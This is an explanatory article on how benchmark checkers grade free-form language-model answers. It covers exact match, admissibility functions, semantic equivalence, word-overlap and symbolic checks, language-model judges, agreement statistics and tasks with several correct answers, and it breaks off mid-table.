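# Semantic Equivalence and Admissibility Functions in Evaluating Free-Form Model Outputs

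## Correctness as a check instead of a label

Researchers evaluate a language model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and counting the tasks it gets right. In older kinds of machine learning, this is easy because the model picks from a closed list of labels, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat, and its prediction is right when it matches the task's label. A model that writes freely doesn't choose from a list, so it can word a right answer differently from the benchmark's stored answer. On some tasks, a right answer can also differ from the stored one in substance.

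The simplest way to grade free-form answers is still to use a label. In this method, called exact match, the evaluator stores a reference answer that is known or assumed to be correct, and accepts a model's answer only if the two texts are equal. Evaluators usually clean up the texts lightly first. In *SQuAD* (2016), a widely used set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages, the comparison ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". If a question has several reference answers, matching any one is enough, so *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) defines exact match as membership in the set of references.

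Even people do poorly under this rule. *SQuAD* collected at least three human answers to each evaluation question and scored the second against the others. People scored 77.0% on the test set. Most mismatches came from inessential words that one person included and another left out ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"), rather than from real disagreement. In *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering dataset, human testers lost credit for typing "0" where the stored answer was "zero".

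Exact match is still in use, and the choice of scoring method can change which model looks better. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) ran two commercial models on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0. Under exact match, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.7. One question had three reference answers, all variants of "round trip through all sites in Milan", so a correct paraphrase about "visiting every site in Milan" scores zero. When a separate model compared the failed answers with the references by meaning, Claude's score rose to 92.8 and Gemini's to 91.7, which put Claude ahead. A judge that saw the passage but not the references put both near 98, but this figure is a poor measure of how many correct answers exact match rejects, because it includes credit for answers to questions that the benchmark marks as unanswerable.

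### The admissible set and the check

For a task x, the admissible set f(x) contains every acceptable answer, whether or not anyone has listed it. For a proposed answer y, the admissibility function A(x, y) returns 1 if y belongs to f(x) and 0 otherwise. Evaluators rarely have either of these in a form that a computer can use, so they run a check, C(x, y), which also returns 1 or 0 and approximates A. The check may be a string rule, a second model acting as judge, a set of tests or a proof tool. Exact match is the special case in which C accepts only one string after any clean-up.

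Keeping A and C apart matters because C is a choice. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, graded answers to trivia questions under several checks. Accuracy was 39% under exact match and 51% under a looser rule that passed an answer if its ROUGE-L score against the reference exceeded 0.3. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed. On a second dataset, where answers vary more in their wording, the same two checks gave 65% and 82%. Within each dataset, the tasks and their admissible sets were the same under both checks.

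How hard it is to build a good check depends on what f(x) looks like. Correct answers to "What is the capital of France?" can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris", but they all mean the same thing, so a check that could recognise paraphrase would be enough.

For the instruction "return a positive element of this list" and the list 1, −1, 3, the answers 1 and 3 are both right, and neither is a rewording of the other. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, use this kind of example and call such a many-answer task "inexact". They separate it from an ambiguous task, which has a reading its writer did not intend. In "find three distinct elements of a given list that sum to zero", "distinct" could refer to positions in the list or to values. Ambiguity is probably a fault in the description, whereas an inexact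 description only leaves out a detail that does not matter. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that about 30% of problems in programming contests lack a unique correct output. For these problems, comparison with one reference fails however well the check handles paraphrase.

Sometimes the evaluator has no stored answer, only a condition that the output must satisfy. A simplified contest problem asks for a lowercase letter in place of each question mark in "??" so that the letter "a" appears in the result. Fifty-one strings qualify, including "aa" and "ab", but the evaluator doesn't need to store them because a line of code can look for the "a". This case overlaps with the many-answer one, but here the condition is written down, so the check can apply it directly to y.

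### Semantic equivalence

Two texts are semantically equivalent if they mean the same thing, and two programs are semantically equivalent if they produce the same output on every valid input. For text, Kuhn and colleagues distinguish having the same meaning from having the same words or the same grammatical form. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France" have the same form but different meanings, while "France's capital is Paris" has a different form from the first sentence but the same meaning. Their working definition is that two sentences mean the same thing if each logically entails the other. The comparison has to include the question, because "Paris" asserts nothing on its own but entails "Paris is the capital of France" when it answers "What is the capital of France?"

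Semantic equivalence is an equivalence relation, which means it is reflexive (every answer is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if y is equivalent to z, then z is equivalent to y) and transitive (if y is equivalent to z and z to w, then y is equivalent to w). An equivalence relation sorts all possible answers into non-overlapping groups called equivalence classes. For text, each class contains all the answers with one meaning. In the examples above, f(x) is one equivalence class for the capital of France, while for the positive element it is a union of classes, one for each positive number in the list.

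If a task demands a list in a particular machine-readable format, an ordinary sentence with the same meaning is wrong. *Compile by Training* (2026) instructs its grading model to ignore quotation marks and letter case where the specification leaves them open, and to enforce a format strictly where the specification names one. Whether two outputs count as equivalent therefore depends on the task as well as on their meaning. The instructions also describe the reference as "one valid answer", which allows for others.

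The definition is cleaner for programs. Dai and colleagues treat a program as a function from inputs to outputs, and programs p and q are equivalent if p(i) = q(i) for every input i. This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so it splits the space of all programs into disjoint classes, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) explains. No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so the usual approach is to run each program on a fixed set of test inputs and group together the programs whose outputs are identical, as in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026).

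Practical tests of equivalence fail differently for code and for text. For code, producing identical outputs on a list of tests is still an equivalence relation, but a coarser one, because two programs that differ only on an untested input land in the same class. For text, a model's judgement of whether two answers mean the same thing may not be an equivalence relation at all. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their entailment test sometimes passes pairs that do not quite match. Small differences can then add up along a chain of such pairs, so that transitivity fails and the groups may depend on the order of comparison. Kuhn and colleagues found that this caused no noticeable problem on their data.

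### False accepts and false rejects

A check can differ from A by passing a wrong answer (a false accept) or failing a correct one (a false reject). Both errors are easy to produce with the ROUGE-L rule above. *SAFER* (2025), a method for filtering model answers, also uses this rule with the threshold of 0.3. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris is the capital of France", and we apply the rule to ten answers.

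| | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 4: "Paris is the capital of France", "The capital of France is Paris", "Paris is France's capital", "The capital is Paris" | 2 false rejects: "Paris", "It's Paris" |
| Wrong answer | 1 false accept: "Berlin is the capital of France" | 3: "Rome", "London", "It's Lyon" |

The sentence about Berlin shares five of its six words with the reference, in order, and scores 0.83. The bare word "Paris" scores 0.29 because the reference is much longer. Each score is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that the two share. The check passes one of the four wrong answers and fails two of the six correct ones, so it counts five answers as correct instead of six. Exact match on the same ten answers would produce no false accepts and five false rejects.

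This example is designed to make the rule fail, and the rule does better on real data. When Kuhn and colleagues graded a sample of 200 answers by hand, the ROUGE-L rule matched their grades on 96% of trivia questions and 89% of conversational questions about a passage.

A good check must do more than treat equivalent answers alike. *GenOS* (2026), a paper on code generation, gives the counterexample of a checker that accepts every program. This checker treats equivalent programs alike, but it is useless because it also accepts incorrect ones. Exact match has the opposite defect. If the reference is correct, exact match never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects equivalent answers that are worded differently from the reference.

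### Where the term comes from

The vocabulary comes from research on conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of candidate answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the correct one. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) considers tasks that have more than one correct answer. Its example is finding evidence for the claim that Michael Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon. The Wikipedia articles on Apollo 11, on Collins and on a 2019 film about the mission each support the claim on their own. If the dataset stores only one of them as the label, a system that finds either of the others gets no credit.

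Fisch and colleagues responded by reinterpreting the label. They suppose that each input x has a set of admissible answers f(x), which nobody knows in full, and that the stored label r is one sample from it. Which answer ends up in the dataset depends on accidents such as who wrote the annotation. Listing the whole of f(x) is usually too much work, so they start from r and expand it. An "admission function" g(x, r, y) returns 1 if the candidate y is acceptable given that r is. The candidates for which g returns 1 make up an inferred set, and the inferred set has to satisfy

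r ∈ {y : g(x, r, y) = 1} ⊆ f(x).

The first part keeps the label in the set. The second keeps the expansion inside the truly admissible answers, so g may reject an admissible answer but may not accept an inadmissible one. In the Collins example, g could use a verifier (a model or person who scores the claim given one article) and accept any article whose score is within a small margin of the stored article's. For short text answers, g could be a few rules for ignoring case and punctuation.

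Fisch and colleagues explicitly assume that a given g stays inside f(x). They consider this natural where users can write down rules for what counts as correct. They also treat the verdict of a randomly chosen human annotator as error-free by design, which in effect defines correctness as whatever that annotator accepts. For a learned g, such as a paraphrase detector, they acknowledge that it will make mistakes and sketch a correction based on its measured rate of false accepts, but they leave the formal proof to later work.

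In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to language models, where the possible answers are all strings of text and cannot be checked one by one. Their admission function A(y) returns 1 if the output y is "good enough" for its prompt. In the experiments, trivia answers had to match exactly after clean-up, and news summaries needed a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.35 against human summaries. For chest X-ray reports, an auxiliary model assigned 14 labels to the generated report and to a radiologist's report, and all 14 had to agree. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that these checks are proxies. They consider asking real users the most reliable admission function, but this is often too expensive. They also prove that their guarantee still holds if the check is stricter than the true standard, as word-for-word matching would be.

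Later papers use "admissible" more loosely. *SAFER* calls an answer "admissible" if it clears the ROUGE-L threshold, and *COIN* (2025) uses "admission function" for sentence similarity, two-way entailment and the one-word verdict of a small language model. In this usage an admissible answer is one that passes the check, so a false answer such as "Berlin is the capital of France" can be admissible.

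### Why code became the standard example

Code has a practical advantage over text because an evaluator can run it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written problems in which a model completes a Python function from a short description. At the time, most evaluators compared generated code with a reference solution, either exactly or with BLEU, a score for overlapping sequences of words. Chen and colleagues objected that matching cannot account for the many programs that do the same thing as the reference. In one HumanEval problem, for example, the model must write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. A loop, a one-line expression and a library call can all do this, but they share little text.

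Chen and colleagues found that programs from their model that behaved differently from the reference often had higher BLEU scores than programs that were equivalent to it. So HumanEval uses unit tests to grade programs by their behaviour, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. Each test runs the function on some input and checks the result, which is much the same way human developers judge code. Chen and colleagues noted that evaluators of ordinary text had to rely on heuristics or human graders.

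Running the program almost entirely removes the problem of wording. If the reference solution passes every test, any equivalent program will too, whatever its variable names or structure, unless it is too slow. Tasks with many correct answers remain awkward. If a task asks for any positive element of a list that contains 1 and 3, a test that expects 1 will fail a program that returns 3. A wrong program can also pass when the tests cover only a few inputs. If the only test feeds in 1, 2, 3 and expects 2, 3, 4, a function that always returns 2, 3, 4 will pass.

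## Comparing an answer with a reference answer

A check that uses a reference answer usually extracts the final answer from the model's response, normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form) and compares it with the reference. Any of these steps can cause a false accept or a false reject. There are many ways to do the comparison.

Suppose a benchmark asks, "A class has 25 pupils and one is absent. What fraction of the class is present?" and stores 24/25 as the reference answer. Three models answer "0.96", "24 out of 25" and "23/25". The first two answers are right and the last is wrong. The table shows the result each comparison method gives for these answers. Two-way entailment and the language-model judge both rely on a trained model, so their rows assume the model makes no mistakes.

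| Comparison | "0.96" (right) | "24 out of 25" (right) | "23/25" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | fail | fail | fail |
| Alias list (24/25, 0.96, 96%) | pass | fail | fail |
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | fail | pass | pass |
| Numeric tolerance of 0.05 | pass | fail | pass |
| Symbolic algebra | pass | fail | fail |
| Two-way entailment | pass | pass | fail |
| Language-model judge | pass | pass | fail |

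### Extraction and normalisation

Models usually reason before they answer, so the check has to find the answer inside a longer response. Benchmarks often require the model to put its final answer in a marked place. In mathematics this is typically a box drawn with LaTeX, the typesetting language for formulas, and a program copies its contents. Other programs take the last number in the response, which would turn "24 out of 25" into 25. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checks, reports that extraction alone can change scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

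Normalisation is the light clean-up that exact match also relies on, and gaps in it cause a large share of false rejects. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four mathematical checkers by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their value. Any rejection of such a rewrite must be a false reject, so no hand grading is needed. The test used 4,990 reference answers and 43 kinds of rewriting, including some that changed the meaning on purpose, and produced 307,420 verdicts.

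The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Two were configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, but disagreed on 49.9% of pairs. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false rejects. For example, it could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a full stop.

These percentages mean that two published scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if the evaluators configured their checkers differently, and papers rarely report the configuration. They don't measure how many points a real model would lose, because models add stray full stops and line breaks less often than Xin's rewrites do.

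### Comparison by rule

An alias list stores several accepted forms of the answer, and an output counts as correct if it exactly matches any of them. In the table, the list matches "0.96" but misses "24 out of 25" because nobody added it. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* found that automatic scores come closer to human judgement as the number of references grows, but extra references are expensive and each one helps less than the last.

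Lists also do badly on ordinary factual questions. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared this kind of matching with manual grading of several models' answers. Matching severely underestimated the models' accuracy, mostly because the models had phrased the stored answer differently. In a typical case from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the stored answer is "8 September 2010" and the model writes "September 8, 2010".

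Word-overlap rules give partial credit and then apply a threshold. The ROUGE-L score from the previous section has a short formula. If the longest shared sequence has L words, the answer has m words and the reference has n, then

precision = L/m, recall = L/n, and ROUGE-L = 2L/(m + n),

where the last expression is the harmonic mean of the other two. Suppose the program splits text at punctuation, so that 24/25 becomes the two words "24" and "25". The answer "24 out of 25" has four words and contains both, so it scores 2×2/(4+2) = 0.67. The wrong answer 23/25 shares only "25" and scores 2×1/(2+2) = 0.5. The right answer 0.96 becomes "0" and "96" and scores zero. A threshold of 0.3 therefore passes the wrong answer and fails a right one. We could exclude 23/25 by raising the threshold to 0.6, but no threshold would rescue 0.96.

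Token F1 uses the same formula but counts shared words in any order. In one example from *Tomayto, Tomahto*, the reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the answer is "P is not equal to NP". This is a different mathematical claim, yet it scores 0.84. "Napoleon" scores zero against "Napoleon's". *Tomayto, Tomahto* also reports 23,260 human ratings of SQuAD answers that did not exactly match the reference. The raters considered 55% of the pairs equivalent. Equivalent answers made up a sizeable portion of every score band above zero, so no token F1 threshold would have cleanly separated good answers from bad ones.

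In mathematics, a check can compare values instead of words. With numeric tolerance, it converts both answers to numbers and accepts the model's answer if the two are close enough. Under an absolute tolerance of 0.05, the wrong answer 23/25 passes when the reference is 0.96, because 23/25 is 0.92. A relative tolerance scales with the size of the reference, so larger references allow larger errors. One of Xin's checkers allowed a relative error of 0.0001. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards, so 10,001 passed for 10,000. Accepting an error of one in 10,000 is reasonable for a measured quantity but wrong for a counting problem.

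A symbolic algebra check tests for exact equality. It parses both answers as mathematical expressions, subtracts one from the other and uses a computer algebra program, such as SymPy, to test whether the difference simplifies to zero. It accepts x(x + 1) as equal to x² + x and 24/25 as equal to 0.96, but rejects 23/25 as a match for 0.96. However, it works only if it can parse both answers. Xin's checker with a symbolic step returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites and accepted the rest. If an evaluator counts a crash as a failed answer, each of these is a false reject.

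Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured how often such rules fail on real model answers. They had GPT-4o label 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets as right or wrong against the reference. On a sample of 1,000, these labels agreed closely with human ones. They then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the responses from one strong model. More than 99% of the answers that passed were right, but on average the checkers rejected 14% of the right answers. They rejected about 22% on the hardest dataset and more than 40% on a set of general science questions. Some of the missed matches can be recognized only from context, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes", or 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem.

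Huang and colleagues also found more false rejects for stronger models. These models solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms. A benchmark with a rule-based check therefore probably underestimates the accuracy of the best models the most.

### Two-way entailment

An entailment classifier takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A two-way check attaches the question to both answers, runs the classifier in each direction and accepts the answer only if the result is "implies" both times. Checking one direction isn't enough. For example, a reference answer of 24/25 of the class being present implies that more than half is present, but "more than half" is not a correct answer to the question.

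Requiring implication in both directions can also be too strict, because an answer may be better than the reference. For a SQuAD question about which acquired condition results in immunodeficiency, the reference answer is "HIV/AIDS". A model's answer added the use of immunosuppressive medication, and human raters accepted it. The reference does not imply this longer answer, so a two-way check should reject it. For this reason, *Tomayto, Tomahto* defines a good answer asymmetrically, as one that contains at least the relevant information in the reference and nothing misleading or excessively superfluous.

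Another weakness of real classifiers is that they learned from complete sentences written by people. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, gave them 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average score was only 0.29. It was 0.27 on another 1,000 pairs, each made of a correct full sentence and the bare reference. A check against a short reference has to handle this second kind of pair.

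Sentence encoders, which turn each text into a vector and measure the angle between the vectors, make the opposite error. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the encoder still gave the two contradictory versions an average similarity of 0.91. Because these scores are averages, we can't tell from them how many pairs a given threshold would pass or fail. Hoche and colleagues were also arguing for a replacement they had trained themselves. Still, an average of 0.27 for pairs that all mean the same thing suggests that an off-the-shelf classifier would wrongly reject many equivalent answers.

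### Grouping answers when closeness is not transitive

Evaluators also compare a model's answers with each other. In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times, and the most frequent answer becomes the final one. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as its baseline. Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's repeated answers spread across groups with different meanings. Both methods need a rule for when two answers count as the same, and some of the checks above don't supply a consistent one.

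Under a tolerance of 0.05, the answer 1.04 matches both 1.00 and 1.08, since it differs from each by 0.04. But 1.00 and 1.08 differ by 0.08 and don't match. The relation is therefore not transitive, though it is reflexive and symmetric. Mathematicians call any reflexive and symmetric relation a tolerance, and *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* (2019) notes that the classes of a tolerance can overlap. Here the classes are {1.00, 1.04} and {1.04, 1.08}, and 1.04 belongs to both.

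A grouping program has to put 1.04 somewhere, and where it goes can depend on the order of the answers. In the procedure that *Propaganda AI* (2025) sets out, the program takes an answer without a group, starts a new group with it and adds the later answers that match it. It does not check whether the added answers match each other. This gives three different results for the same three numbers:

- In the order 1.00, 1.04, 1.08, the groups are {1.00, 1.04} and {1.08}.
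- In the order 1.08, 1.04, 1.00, the groups are {1.08, 1.04} and {1.00}.
- If 1.04 comes first, all three answers form one group.

Suppose the model also answered 2.00 twice. If 1.04 comes first, its group wins the vote three to two. In either of the other orders, the vote is a tie.

Entailment classifiers can break transitivity too. A classifier might score A and B at 0.6, B and C at 0.6, and A and C at 0.4, so a cut-off of 0.5 links the first two pairs but not the third. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) describes a looser version of the check, which requires entailment in at least one direction and no contradiction. This version isn't transitive even with a perfect classifier. If the question is where someone was born, "Paris" and "Lyon" both imply "France", so both match it, but they contradict each other. If "France"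 comes first in the list, "Paris" and "Lyon" end up in the same group.

Rounding would restore transitivity, because two numbers would count as equivalent exactly when they round to the same value. But then 1.04 and 1.06 would count as different, because they round to 1.0 and 1.1, while 1.00 and 1.04 would count as equivalent even though they are further apart.

This matters when an evaluator saves effort by grading only one answer per group. If the reference is 1.00 and all three answers are in one group, an evaluator who passes 1.04 would also pass 1.08, which would fail on its own. It matters little when the evaluator compares each answer directly with the reference, because the reference stays the same.

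### A language model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer matches. It can use the question to work out that 180 minutes is the same as 3 hours. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge because many of its answers are numbers, percentages or names with several equivalent forms.

The instructions to the judge define what counts as a match. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used a ready-made grader from the RAGAS software library, which returns 0 for "No Alignment", 2 for "Partial Alignment" and 4 for "Exact Alignment". The grader runs twice, swapping the order of the answer and the reference, because models can favour whichever text comes first. It then divides each score by 4 and averages the results, so a 4 and a 2 give 0.75. An evaluator who needs a yes or no still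 has to choose a cut-off.

*SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses five different models as judges, which vote yes or no on each answer. The judges "accept semantically equivalent paraphrases and numerical forms, but reject contradictory or incomplete ...". An answer counts as correct if at least three judges accept it.

Much of the evidence for the common objection that language models are unreliable judges comes from judges that had no reference answer and had to work out for themselves whether an answer was right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared judging with and without a reference on hard MATH problems. It measured agreement with the true grades using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without the reference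 and 0.98 with it, and a far smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 with it. However, the grades treated as true came from Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, so the scores show how well the judges reproduced the checker's grades, including any correct answers it rejected.

Chandak and colleagues also ran a test with human graders, which is better evidence for ordinary language. They took questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two multiple-choice benchmarks of expert knowledge, removed the choices and had four leading models answer freely. The graders then marked 800 responses on each benchmark. They kept 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond for the analysis, all of which two annotators considered specific enough and limited to one right answer.

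Recent models that saw the reference agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Judges without a reference did clearly worse, and for the strongest of them, over 80% of the errors were false accepts. The human graders also worked from the reference, since few people could grade such questions unaided. This probably favours judges that do the same, but when the reference is right, we want answers to be graded against it.

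So the objection is strong against judges without a reference and much weaker, but still valid, against judges with one. In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, which used 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The verifier's results are far worse than the near-perfect agreement that Chandak and colleagues found on the same benchmark, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge is accurate just because it has a reference. Accuracy also depends on the model and the difficulty of the comparison. In another study from the survey, general-purpose models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

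A grader can also combine rules with a model judge. Huang and colleagues ran a rule-based checker first and passed only the rejected answers to a model. The rules rarely accept a wrong answer, so only their rejections need a second check. The combination raised the share of right answers accepted by about 3 percentage points, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still right.

How much a model improves on rule-based checking depends on the form of the answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that, of 50,000 answers across many subjects that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted, a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% and a trained model 78.7%. The rules did worst on lists and free text. Because Gemini had accepted every answer in the sample, this test can't measure how often either checker accepts wrong answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared the two kinds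 of checker as a source of feedback for training models. The choice of checker made little difference when the answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a large difference when they were complex mathematical objects.

### Agreement with people and between judges

The usual way to validate a judge is to have people grade the same answers. Raw agreement is the fraction of answers on which the two verdicts coincide. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's κ instead:

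κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e).

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement we would expect if each grader assigned verdicts at random in the same overall proportions. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Han and colleagues tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers, each of which three human experts had graded against a reference. The average κ between two humans was 0.801. Only half of the models (27) reached or exceeded the normal range of human agreement, with κ between about 0.77 and 0.81, so the choice of judge matters. They also warn against using correlation alone. In their example, a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a κ of only 0.45, because it ranks the answers well despite giving them the wrong grades.

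Raw agreement can also be high when κ is only moderate. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and graded them against references. Because a model may grade its own answers too generously, Julka had Llama-3.3-70B, from a different model family, regrade the saved free-text answers. The two judges agreed on 92–99% of answers, depending on the run, but κ ranged from 0.52 to 0.97. The lowest κ came from a run of medical questions in which about 95% of the answers were right.

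Suppose two judges grade 200 answers and each rejects 10, but only 5 of the answers they reject are the same. They disagree on 10 answers and agree on 190, so P_o is 0.95. Two judges who each accepted 95% of answers at random would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, so P_e is 0.905 and κ = (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.47. If each judge had instead rejected 100 answers and they still disagreed on 10, P_e would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.90.

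Because the judges agree on 95% of answers, switching from one to the other would change few grades. The κ of 0.47 reflects their poor agreement on which answers are wrong. At least one judge rejected 15 answers, but both rejected only 5 of them. A judge that accepts everything would also agree with either of them on 95% of answers, but its κ would be zero.

With so few wrong answers, κ is also unstable. If the two judges had agreed on 6 rejections instead of 5, κ would have risen from 0.47 to 0.58. Julka attributes the low value to this instability, and reports that switching to the second judge changed none of the paper's main comparisons. An evaluator learns more from the false-accept and false-reject rates than from κ, and can also use them to correct a benchmark score for the judge's errors.

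Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share mistakes. Shared mistakes also make a panel of judges less useful. If five judges each erred independently on 10% of answers, a majority would err on less than 1%. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study of nine leading judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

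### Errors in the reference

All of these methods treat the reference as correct, so they inherit its errors. If someone had mistakenly stored 23/25 as the answer to the question about the class, symbolic algebra would pass "23/25" and fail the correct answer, "0.96". A perfect judge told to match the reference would do the same.

Wrong reference answers are not rare. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in the code benchmark HumanEval. In one sample of questions to be translated into database queries, 62% had annotation errors. References can also be right but incomplete. One study in the survey collected answers that a check had marked wrong, to use as examples of bad answers in training. Of these, 16.4% were correct and had been marked wrong because the stored answers were incomplete or the equivalence test had failed.

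A better comparison method cannot correct a wrong reference answer. A judge could overrule the reference, but only by relying on its own knowledge of the subject, and judges that do this are much less accurate. The evaluator has to check the references, for example by having people review questions where several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the reference.

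## Tasks with several different correct answers

Checking an output against a correct reference answer can still give the wrong result if the task has other correct answers, as when a benchmark asks for any positive element of a list.

### Where the extra answers come from

A user who asks for a positive element presumably doesn't mind which one comes back, so the check should accept any of them. Dai and colleagues suspect that most requests for code also leave choices open. For example, a user who wants a script to pull all the customers out of a data file may not say whether to print or save them, or in what order.

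Other tasks are ambiguous, and each answer fits only one reading. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) discusses the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and the two readings need different database queries. A user who meant one reading gets the wrong films from the query for the other. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to accept any answer the wording allows or only the one the user meant.

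The evaluator can also cause this problem by storing too few answers, as in the SQuAD question about immunodeficiency. The question itself is fine, and the evaluator only needs to add the missing answers.

### How common many-answer tasks are

The best counts come from programming contests, where the organisers have to decide which outputs to accept. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have several correct answers. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) also estimates about a quarter for its validation set. It compared the outputs of correct human solutions and assumed that a problem had several correct answers if a single test input led to five or more distinct outputs, or to two outputs that each came from more than one solution.

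The 30% figure that Dai and colleagues cite comes from *CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark of Codeforces problems. In a random sample of 100 problems, 30 needed a special judge, a program that checks whether an output is valid. The margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so 30% is compatible with a quarter.

Some of these problems offer no meaningful choice. Dai and colleagues searched the 408 problems in CodeElo for descriptions that explicitly allow several answers and found 64. In 33 of them, only the letter case could vary, such as "YES" or "Yes". That left 31 problems, or 8% of the total, though the search would have missed any problem that allows several answers without saying so. The share varies between contests. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports that 6 of 39 problems from USACO, an American computing olympiad, needed custom checkers.

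### What a single reference does to the score

Suppose a task has k correct answers. A model that is always right gives answer i with probability pᵢ, and the benchmark's author happened to store answer i with probability qᵢ. If the check accepts only the stored answer, the model's expected score is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ.

If a task has four correct answers, and the model and the task's author each choose one uniformly and independently, the chance that their answers match is 4 × (1/4 × 1/4), or 25%. A perfect model is therefore marked wrong on three out of four such tasks, on average. If a quarter of a benchmark's tasks are like this and the rest have one correct answer each, a perfect model scores about 81% overall.

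The formula also shows that a single reference rewards models for sharing the author's preferences among correct answers. Suppose the author stores the first answer 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. A model that is always correct and has the same preferences scores 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%. A model that is also always correct but gives the second answer 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time scores 16%.

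Program tests make this worse because a program usually has to pass every test, so a valid but different output on a single test can fail the whole program. *ScaleBox* (2026), a system for running such tests, notes that exact match often rejects correct programs on problems with several valid solutions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* graded such problems against the output that most human solutions produced, which probably helps models that make the same choices as human programmers.

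### Voting and semantic entropy

Majority voting, which picks a model's most frequent answer, needs no reference answer. It works well if the correct samples agree on one answer while the errors differ from each other, but on a task with several correct answers, the correct samples can differ too.

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times. Three correct answers get 22, 20 and 18 votes, and one wrong answer gets 40. The model is right 60% of the time, but the wrong answer wins the vote. If the question had only one correct answer, that answer would get all 60 correct votes and win. More samples don't help, because they only make it more certain that the answer with 40% will beat the one with 22%. A stricter rule could require the winner to have at least half the votes. Here it would return no answer, which is safer but discards the answers of a model that is usually right.

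Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it as a warning sign that a model may be wrong. Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning using two-way entailment, and adds up the probabilities in each group. If group c has total probability p(c) for question x, the semantic entropy is

SE(x) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

In one example, a model assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". Treating these as three separate answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the two versions of "Paris" lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects the model's low uncertainty.

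Kuhn and colleagues found that this measure predicted accuracy better than earlier ones on trivia questions and questions about a passage, which usually have one correct answer. With several correct answers, it can mislead:

| What the model's samples contain | Share correct | Semantic entropy |
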